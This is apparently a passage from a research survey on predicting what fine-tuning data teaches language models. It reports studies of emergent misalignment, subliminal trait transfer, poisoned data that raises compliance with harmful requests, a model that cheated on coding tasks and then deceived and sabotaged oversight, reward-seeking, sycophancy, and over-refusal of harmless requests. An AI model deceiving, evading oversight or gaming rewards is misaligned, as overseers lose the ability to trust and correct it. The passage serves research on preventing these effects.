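Swapping labels worked better than removing pairs, and penalising tokens worked better than ignoring them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this pattern directly by changing the same influential examples in different ways. They study abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstentions and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. Giving more weight to examples at the "helpful" end should make abstention more likely, while giving more weight to those at the "harmful" end should make it less likely.

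They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers as abstentions. Deleting and doubling had weak and unstable effects in all four models, often no better than the same change to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights did not help. Rewriting the answers had a much larger effect. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

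| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting can do more than reweighting because it can add a pull in the right direction, while deletion only removes an example's pull in the wrong one. In the small model, with data of 1, 2 and 3 and a target of 4, the mean starts at 2. Deleting the 1 moves it to 2.5, doubling the weight of the 3 moves it to 2.25, and changing the 1 to a 7 moves it to 4.

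This does not explain why influential examples were better to rewrite than random ones. Luo and colleagues found that many examples from both ends of the ranking involved unanswerable questions. One "harmful" example asked about two obscure pieces of music, and the original answer made vague claims about both. In OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by the size of their influence, regardless of sign, worked almost as well as using the sign. Influence scores may therefore be better at finding data relevant to a behaviour than at predicting the effect of deleting that data.

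Rewriting also made OLMo2-7B decline more questions that it could have answered, so the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%. This side effect was worse when Luo and colleagues used the method to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. Rewriting the "helpful" examples raised OLMo2-7B's score on one test of such requests from 79 to 88, but its score for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 52 to 25.

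They also rewrote answers to encourage compliance with harmful requests. On the same test, the score fell to 33 when the rewritten answers were in "helpful" examples and to 35 when they were in random ones. So making 2.5% of the answers bad can do serious damage even when the examples are chosen at random. For our developer, correcting the promises in the faulty dialogues is probably better than deleting the dialogues, as long as someone knows the right answer in each case.

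### A ranking is not a prediction

If the developer ranks 10,000 faultless dialogues by their influence on false promises, one of them will still come first. Scores of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 give the same order as scores of 300, 200 and 100, so the order does not show whether training on the dialogues will produce false promises. Adding up the scores does not solve this, because sums are unreliable for large sets of examples. The developer also has to name the behaviour before scoring anything, so a ranking for false promises does not show whether the same dialogues will make the assistant rude.

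In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated test questions from under 5% to about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made little difference. The ranking was therefore useful, but the low-ranked examples were still harmful, since training on only the least influential 5% gave a rate of about 20%.

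The ranking of examples also depended on the model. The rank correlation between scores was 0.75 to 0.85 for two training runs of the same model. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on bad advice about cars and sometimes negative on career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, choosing examples with WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, changed the misalignment rate as much as choosing them with influence scores. A developer who only needs to separate obviously bad examples from good ones may not need influence estimates.

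A ranking is even less informative when some examples encourage a behaviour and others discourage it. Suppose 100 dialogues each score 3 for false promises and another 400 each score −1. The total is −100, which suggests the assistant will make fewer false promises. But if the 400 are nearly identical, most of them may add little after the first few dozen, and the assistant could end up making more false promises.

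In a similar case, Goodfire's researchers grouped the pairs in OLMo 2's preference data by their similarity to changes in the model's behaviour. One group rewarded complying with harmful requests and another rewarded refusing them. The model became more willing to comply, although the second group should have taught it the opposite. The scores separate the two groups, but they do not explain why the first had more effect. To know in advance which group will have more effect, the developer needs a forecast for the whole dataset, like the one Sun, Conmy and Engels make for changes in a model's values in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* The developer could then use that forecast to decide what to filter.

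## Why can a harmless-looking dataset change a model in unexpected ways?

A model can learn more than its training examples show, so our developer may not be able to forecast the effect of the 10,000 dialogues by reading a sample of them. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

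Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the conditions that produce the effect. In each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 questions chosen to bring out misaligned behaviour. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A copy trained on wrong advice about cars gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion for making money quickly.

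| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct code or correct advice | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment, but less than with bad advice |
| Obviously wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
| Subtly wrong advice | Slightly more misalignment than with obviously wrong advice |
| The same wrong data, on a GPT-4o without safety training | About as much misalignment |
| Health advice, 25% of it subtly wrong | Mild misalignment |
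| Code, 75% of it insecure | Mild misalignment |

The correct answers are the important control because they respond to the same questions, so neither the subject nor the fine-tuning itself explains the misalignment. The result for subtly wrong advice is more worrying in practice because a person checking the data would most easily miss these errors.

The size of the effect is hard to guess, even from results on other kinds of data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying almost entirely coherent. With health advice, a quarter of the data was enough to cause misalignment, but with code it took three quarters.

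The kind of misbehaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have missed these changes.

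### Characters learned in pretraining

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, added each one's direction to the original model's activations, and observed how the answers changed. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

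The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text when a morally questionable character is speaking. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including some who give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by making the model imitate one of these characters more strongly, so the model also picks up the rest of that character's behaviour.

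Training might change a general character instead of 6,000 separate facts because averaging the gradients preserves what the examples share. Suppose each example's gradient has an entry of 10 in a direction that no other example shares, and an entry of 1 in the direction of the character. In the average gradient, each unshared direction has an entry of only 10/6,000, or about 0.0017, but the character's direction keeps its entry of 1. A training step based on this average therefore lowers each example's loss about sixty times as much through the character (1 × 1) as through the example's own direction (10 × 0.0017). A weak tendency shared by the whole dataset can thus affect the model more than what a reader would notice in any single example.

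In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they traced the features to a million web documents from a pretraining collection, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining, although it doesn't show that the features would be missing without those documents.

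Further support comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, the model also became broadly misaligned. They think the misaligned character was probably already in the model and easy to bring out, because a score contains far less information than a written answer. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

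The explanation is still incomplete. Obviously wrong advice mostly strengthened features related to sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice strengthened one related to understatement, and no single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The change was also easy to reverse. The insecure-code model's misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. The same flawed dialogues could therefore do lasting damage if they came at the end of training, but almost none if enough good data followed them.

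### The same text in two different models

Even sound data can worsen a fault the model already has. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Fine-tuning it on benign text written by people made these suggestions more common. Nobody could have predicted this from the text without knowing about the model's fault.

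Subliminal learning is a purer example of the same problem. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have no apparent connection with the trait. In a typical case, from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tell one model, the teacher, that its favourite colour is emerald and ask it for lists of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers without showing it the instruction. After training, the student is often more likely than before to name emerald or a related colour as its favourite. According to Cloud and colleagues, traits pass this way when the teacher and student start from the same model, but mostly do not otherwise.

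Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it cannot move away from the teacher's goal and will usually move closer.

The reasoning is short. Let Δ be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference from these outputs with a step of size η, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

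Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step cannot point against the teacher's. The overlap between the two steps is zero only if the teacher's step left these particular outputs unchanged. The argument does not depend on what the outputs contain.

We can see the role of the starting point in a model with two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. The model outputs the number a + b, and b measures its preference for emerald. Training the teacher to prefer emerald raises its b to 0.1, so its output also rises to 0.1. The student trains only on this number. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5, one step raises the student's a and b by 0.05 each, giving it a slight preference for emerald. If the student had started out differently, so that it output a − b, the same step would raise a by 0.05 but lower b by 0.05, reducing its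 preference for emerald.

The two students trained on the same data and changed in opposite directions. Any method that looks only at the text must make the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Reading the text more carefully cannot fix this, because the missing information is in the model.

The theorem covers one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many. Zhao and Zhong note that other researchers have found the effect brittle, but their own experiments show it in several settings. They tested colours, animals and cities as traits, using models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from several families. The training text included numbers, random tokens, symbols for chemical elements, solutions to mathematics problems and Python code. They removed outputs that explicitly mentioned the trait.

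They also measured how much each student's preference for every other trait changed. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's preference for some other trait rose more than its preference for the teacher's trait. For instance, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". So even a developer who knows exactly how the teacher was altered may look for the wrong change in the student.

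All of these students started from the same model as their teachers. Our developer would have a similar setup if an earlier version of the assistant had written some of the new dialogues. Even if the developer removed every dialogue with a visible fault, the assistant could still pick up the earlier version's other habits.

### Different models from the same data

Even if the developer knows both the dialogues and the assistant's exact parameters, the outcome still depends on chance, for example on the order of the training examples. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one digit. One of these images received a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came later.

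A forecast that averages over such accidents may leave out what the developer most needs to know. Suppose the assistant makes false promises in 5% of its replies after every run on the old data. With the new dialogues, the rate falls to 1% in half of the runs and rises to 9% in the other half. The average is still 5%, but the developer will deploy a single assistant, which will make false promises in either 1% or 9% of its replies.

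The distributional approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues deals with this by predicting how the distribution of outcomes over many training runs depends on the dataset, instead of predicting one value of f(w) for each set of weights. In experiments, they found training examples that drastically changed this distribution without necessarily changing its mean. A method that estimates only average effects would give an example a score near zero if it left the mean unchanged.

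When influence is a change in a distribution, it isn't obvious how to rank examples. Panda and colleagues compare two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by a full point, but in only one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who will retrain once should remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

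Their method, f-INE, treats influence as a statistical test. Imagine that somebody sees the result of a training run and has to guess whether a certain set of examples was in the data. Let α be the share of runs with the examples that they mistake for runs without them, and β the share of runs without the examples that they mistake for runs with them. The influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the guesses are no better than tossing a coin, α and β are both 0.5 and μ is 0, which means that the effect of the examples is lost in the randomness of training. If α is 0.16 and β is 0.5, μ is about 1, and the two distributions lie one standard deviation apart. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar small steps, the results approach this bell-curve form, so that one number is enough to rank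 examples.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. f-INE instead takes measurements at many points during one run. At each point it compares the target's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the examples and one that leaves them out. A second model trained alongside helps remove trends that would make successive measurements depend on one another. The method then tries many cut-offs between the two groups of measurements and keeps the value of μ furthest from zero. Because these values are noisy, keeping the most extreme one tends to overstate the influence.

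The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and a small instruction dataset with 50 added examples slanted against Joe Biden. f-INE placed more than 60% of these in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. Over the whole poisoned dataset, its scores also varied 64% less, relative to their size, between three training runs. On mislabelled pictures of digits, it did no better than TracIn. Our developer can use f-INE to check whether an apparent effect is larger than the noise, but this requires a training run, so f-INE is more useful for checking a forecast than for making one.

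### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the assistant writes the replies during training. The developer chooses the refund requests and the grader, but has no fixed pool of replies to score beforehand. Each update also changes the replies that the next update will use.

Small accidents in training can therefore grow into large differences between models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose the reward for each of its own answers. Some of the models claimed human-like feelings, one kind spoke like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. This toy project is an extreme case, since the grader changed along with the model, but nobody could have predicted the differences between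 the 60 runs from the prompts, which were identical.

Researchers can still describe what happens at each step. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait's average level T changes according to the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × change in s]

Here s is the amount of the trait in a reply, and ω is the reply's probability after the update divided by its probability before. E is the average over the old model's replies, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second term is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery. It matters only if the same reply can show a different amount of the trait after the update, as may happen when researchers measure the trait in the model's activations.

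Suppose an assistant has ten equally likely replies to a request, five correct and five wrong. Four of the correct replies and one of the wrong ones contain flattery. The grader rewards only correctness, and an update raises the probability of each correct reply from 10% to 12% and lowers that of each wrong one to 8%. The share of flattering replies rises from 50% to 4 × 12% + 8% = 56%, although flattery did not affect the reward. This rise of 0.06 equals the covariance between flattery (1 if present, 0 if absent) and the factor by which the update multiplies each reply's probability (1.2 or 0.8).

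Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Each prompt included a hint that somebody else had suggested a certain option. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every hint in the test, where all the hints were wrong. With four options, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a weak model could get more reward by following the training hints. Training on ordinary problems with a reward for correctness therefore taught the model to agree with the user.

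The Price equation closely matched the measured changes, but it describes an update more than it predicts one, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. Measurements from the start of training can also go out of date. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies traits that pass to a model through the scores of a judge model. In one set of experiments, a measure taken on the starting model's outputs correlated at 0.65 with the eventual transfer. But the relationship between scores and trait shifted as the model's outputs changed. Late in training, the direction of this relationship agreed with the final result in 51 of 102 cases, which is no better than chance.

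For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average ω between replies with and without the trait, where p is the share of replies that have it. If that difference is the same, a trait found in half of the replies grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%, and a trait that never appears cannot grow. The model's initial tendencies therefore greatly affect which traits reinforcement learning strengthens. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls such patterns "rich-get-richer dynamics".

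*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score instead of just doing the task.

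The effect of variety is easiest to see by counting practice. In 1,000 training steps on one kind of task, a skill specific to that task gets 1,000 steps of practice. If the steps are spread over 100 kinds of task, each specific skill gets only ten, while a strategy that works for all of them still gets 1,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, splits a model's expected reward on a task in the same spirit:

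expected reward = p × (reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise)

where p is the probability of reward-seeking. In its simulations, reward-seeking took over once the number of environments passed a threshold, and the threshold was higher when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. This assumes that reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The post itself warns against taking the details seriously.

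Experiments on real models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader's preferences when these conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

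Broad effects can also be good. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training did not cover. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much smaller gains with other models. They suspect their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

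## Can a model's internal activations show what a dataset will teach it?

The same text can change two models in opposite directions, so a forecast has to account for the model as well as the data. Our developer can do this without any training by running the new dialogues through the current assistant and recording its activations. If overpromising corresponds to a direction in the assistant's activations, the developer can measure how strongly the recorded activations point in that direction. A high measurement would suggest that training on the dialogues will make the assistant overpromise more.

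### Turning a trait into a direction

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits, in 2025. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, follow their recipe:

1. Write instructions that tell the model to show the trait, and others that tell it to do the opposite.
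2. Collect the model's replies under both kinds of instruction, and discard any that are incoherent or ignore the instructions.
3. At each layer of the model, average the activations for each kind of reply and subtract one average from the other.
4. Add each layer's difference to the activations while the model answers new questions, and keep the layer where this strengthens the trait most. Adding a vector to activations in this way is known as steering.

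The subtraction removes what the two kinds of reply have in common, such as their language and subject, and leaves the persona vector, v.

The dataset needs a direction too. The projection difference, which Kowal and colleagues used to score single examples, can also be averaged over a whole dataset:

projection difference = average of [a(dataset reply) − a(model's own reply)] · v / ‖v‖

Here a stands for the activations, and dividing by the length of v leaves only its direction. Suppose one set of dialogues averages 3 along the direction for overpromising, and the assistant's own replies to the same customers average 2.8. Another set averages 2, but the assistant's own replies to those customers average 0.5. The second set should change the assistant more, even though it contains less overpromising, because its projection difference is 1.5 instead of 0.2.

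This assumes that a direction found before training still has the same meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, because the vectors it extracted for four traits from early pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B could still steer the finished assistant. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method yields no usable direction for some traits, although a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model can work. The dialogues might therefore still teach a trait even if our developer fails to find a direction for it.

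### Why activations might contain the answer

Subliminal learning is a good test of the idea because the training text has no visible connection with the trait the student picks up. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher model's activations on average, and how training on the teacher's lists of numbers shifts the student's activations. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's shift pointed increasingly in the same direction as the teacher's. In students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, the cosine similarity between the two shifts stayed at about 0.1.

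The direction also seems to cause the effect. When Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's activations but left the instruction in place, students trained on the resulting numbers picked up almost none of the preference. Steering an untrained model with the direction a student had learned also produced the preference.

Their explanation is that the same direction changes what the model writes about animals and, slightly, which numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same model can predict the numbers better by learning the direction, so it also acquires the preference. In another model, the same direction may not affect the numbers, so training on them would not teach that model the preference.

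This suggests a way to predict which preferences a student will acquire. Blank and colleagues took the teacher's direction for each of 16 animals, steered the untrained model with it, and recorded how often the model named the animal as its favourite. For Qwen2.5-7B, these rates had a correlation of 0.752 with the trained students' rates. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences either. Steering worked well for peacocks, but students showed no preference for them after two passes over the data, though they did after ten.

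So the forecast can identify which preferences a dataset can pass on, but not how much training this takes. It also does not account for the training method. Students trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam did not learn the direction, because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Blank and colleagues found that the numbers passed on preferences only when they used LoRA, not when they trained all the parameters. Finally, the forecast requires the teacher's activations, which our developer would not have if another company had supplied the dialogues.

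### Adding a dataset's activations to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to obtain the direction from the data alone. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), has four steps:

1. Run every training example through the untrained model and record the activations at its last token, in every layer.
2. Average these over the n examples: h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.
3. Ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations at every layer: new activations = a + αh. The scaling coefficient α sets the strength.
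4. Sample several answers to each question and count how many show the behaviour.

Unlike a persona vector, which is a difference between two kinds of text, h contains everything the examples have in common, including their subject and format. MDF therefore relies on the hidden preference being strong enough to detect alongside these other features.

Wang and colleagues tested MDF on datasets written by models told to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had removed any example visibly linked to the preference. The table shows what percentage of the time Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

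| Preference | Before training | MDF forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. GPT-4o read the same datasets and detected nothing, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. But Wang and colleagues overstate MDF's accuracy when they write that it reliably captures the magnitude of the change. For Reagan, it predicted a rise of 12.6 percentage points, but the actual rise was 89. In another model, Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted a panda rate of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%.

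Adding one fixed vector to every layer cannot produce strong effects, because a large α stops the model from writing coherently. In a separate test of different values of α on the Reagan data, the rate peaked at about 21% with α = 2. At α = 3 the model began to write repetitive nonsense, and the rate fell. Training, by contrast, can change a model's preference completely and leave its writing intact.

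For New York City, MDF got even the direction of the change wrong. A control experiment suggests that this happened because almost any fine-tuning of this kind removed the model's tendency to name New York, while the biased data may have preserved a little of it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data from a model without the preference reduced the rate of naming New York from 75.8% to 0.8%. MDF missed this drop as well, forecasting no substantial change for the ordinary data.

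### How MDF chooses its strength

The choice of α matters because a researcher who knows the outcome could pick the value whose result comes closest to it. The paper's main text is ambiguous, since it describes trying values from 0 to 8 and selecting "the best result". An appendix gives a different rule, to choose the strength that brings out the behaviour most while the model still writes coherently.

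Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions about either safety topics or other subjects, then tested it with 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers when they added the dataset's average at different strengths.

| Dataset | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
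| Safety topics | 48.00 | 46.00 | 40.75 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 | 41.85 |
| Other topics | 40.35 | 41.00 | 40.75 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 | 44.85 |

The paper reports 47.25 and 52.10 as its forecasts. Each is the highest rate among the positive strengths, which is the selection rule the appendix describes. Wang and colleagues do not seem to have fitted α to the outcome, because α = 1 would have come closer to the true result in both cases.

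However, this rule almost guarantees that MDF will forecast a rise. The model is unchanged at α = 0, so the highest rate over a range that includes zero cannot be lower than the starting rate, apart from chance differences between samples. MDF therefore could not have predicted the fall for New York City. It could only have reported little change, which it does when the predicted change is below a threshold. The researcher must also choose this threshold, which varies between models and tasks.

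In the top row of the table, subtracting the average of the safety data raised the rate of unsafe answers as much as adding it did. This is a further reason for doubt, because subtracting a direction towards unsafe behaviour should have made the model safer. Disturbing the activations in either direction may have weakened the model's refusals, although a random vector did not have this effect. The actual rise after training on this dataset was only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

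MDF needs little computation and little data. For the panda data it took 449 seconds on one GPU, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B. With only four of the 8,747 Reagan examples and α = 1, the forecast was 15.6%, close to the 18.2% from 128 examples. But every example in these datasets came from a model with the same hidden preference. If only a tenth of our developer's dialogues carried a hidden preference, its contribution to the average would shrink to about a tenth, and the other dialogues could easily hide it. Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures for future work.

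### When hundreds of values move together

Forecasting many behaviours at once avoids some of these problems, because ranking the changes is enough. Olmo 3 7B suits this because its developers published a model and the data for each training stage. Researchers have scored it on 265 values, from intellectual property rights to luxury, using almost 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions made the model safer, DPO made it less safe again, and reinforcement learning changed little.

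To forecast such changes, the researchers gave each value a direction and projected a training dataset's average signal onto each direction. They expected the values with the largest projections to rise most. For Olmo and several other open models, the predicted ranking usually agreed with the actual ranking better than chance, but the researchers consider their results somewhat inconclusive.

One reason is that many of the values depend on refusal. Refusing to copy a book may be the reply that best respects intellectual property, and refusing a different request may best protect children. If training makes a model refuse more often, all such values rise together. A forecaster who correctly predicts this one change will put hundreds of values in roughly the right order without knowing anything else about them. When the researchers rewrote the questions so that refusing was no longer a natural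 reply, the changes still followed the old pattern, though less closely, so some broader tendency towards caution seems to link these values. The forecasts were sometimes more accurate than an ordering based on refusal alone, so they contain some further information, but much less than 265 separate predictions would suggest.

The forecasts were almost the same when they used only 1% of a dataset, as we would expect if the signal is spread throughout the data. For a dataset of 100,000 examples, that is 1,000 examples, and the sampling error of their average is about 3% of the standard deviation between examples. But a small sample is unreliable for finding something rare. If one dialogue in 1,000 taught a serious fault, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one such dialogue.

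Text embeddings, which do not depend on the model being trained, worked better than activations for supervised fine-tuning, but activations worked better for preference data. Activations also gave a useful forecast for a dataset of buggy code, where the embeddings reflected only ordinary programming requests.

Even with a sensible direction, the forecast for one preference dataset was wrong. Suppose we rate replies for safety from 0 to 10. The preferred reply in a pair scores 4, the rejected one scores 2, and the model's own reply would score 8. A forecast based on the +2 difference within the pair predicts a safer model. But both responses are much less safe than what the model already writes, and training on pairs like this made the model less safe. Our developer therefore has a reason to compare preference data with the assistant's current replies as well.

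What a model has already learned also affects how much new data changes it. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs, the swapped data made the model safer and had a larger, more predictable effect than the original pairs. The swap didn't change the size of the differences between responses, but the swapped data reinforced what Olmo had already learned.

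### Forecasts from preference data

Preference data suits these methods because each pair already contrasts a preferred response with a rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that appear more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. They find these concepts by grouping sparse autoencoder features that tend to be active together, rather than choosing them in advance.

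They also group the preference pairs by which concepts appear in either response, regardless of which response the label favours. For each group of features in each pair, a positive score means that the features appear more in the preferred response, and a negative score means the opposite. The forecast for a group of pairs is then

Δ = average score inside the group − average score in the rest of the data

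Suppose features linked to refusal score −0.4 in pairs about dangerous requests and +0.1 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5, so the data should teach the model to refuse such requests less. The subtraction is necessary because preferred responses may, for example, be longer and so contain more of almost every feature. Bhalla and colleagues also calculate Δ separately on each half of the data and keep only results with the same sign in both.

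They tested the forecasts by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open collection of post-training data, and comparing its responses before and after DPO. Predicted and actual changes in the features agreed closely, with an R² of 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains. For effects specific to one kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. The prompts behind each of these effects often made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

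The 0.9 is the strongest quantitative result for any of these methods, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from Dolci, so the test does not show how the model would behave with unfamiliar users. A close straight-line relation also shows only that larger signals go with larger changes. Before training, a developer would not know the slope of the line, so they could not convert a signal of −0.5 into a number of lost refusals.

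Some of the forecasts held up outside Dolci. The method indicated that the data rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and on standard safety tests the model did become more willing to comply after DPO. The same happened with three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Bhalla and colleagues also picked out four odd effects tied to particular prompts:

- agreeing too readily with users' speculations about physics
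- writing fan fiction on questionable themes
- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- adding links, almost all of them invented, to replies on sensitive subjects

All four behaviours became more common after DPO. Nobody had to suspect them beforehand, which is an advantage over methods that begin with a named trait. The physics case also shows how specific a forecast may need to be, because the model's overall agreement with users hardly changed.

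The method has trouble with effects that come from elsewhere in training or from related concepts. After Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They found many more such examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suggest that other preference pairs had strengthened what the model had learned from them.

Their theory treats concepts as independent. In the ideal solution of DPO, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

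old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its old behaviour. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from bold text, tables, emoji and so on, the effect of each is separate too. But when Bhalla and colleagues changed the training to suppress one kind of formatting, the others usually became rarer as well. A forecast for each concept alone would miss such effects.

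### Predicting how one value affects others

Liu and colleagues tested persona vectors on this kind of connection. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 values and measured all 66 in every copy. They did this for four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning.

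To measure a value, they used situations in which it conflicts with another, 11,188 in all, and a language model judged how far each reply followed it. If a is a model's average score for the value before training and a′ is its score afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore gives 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

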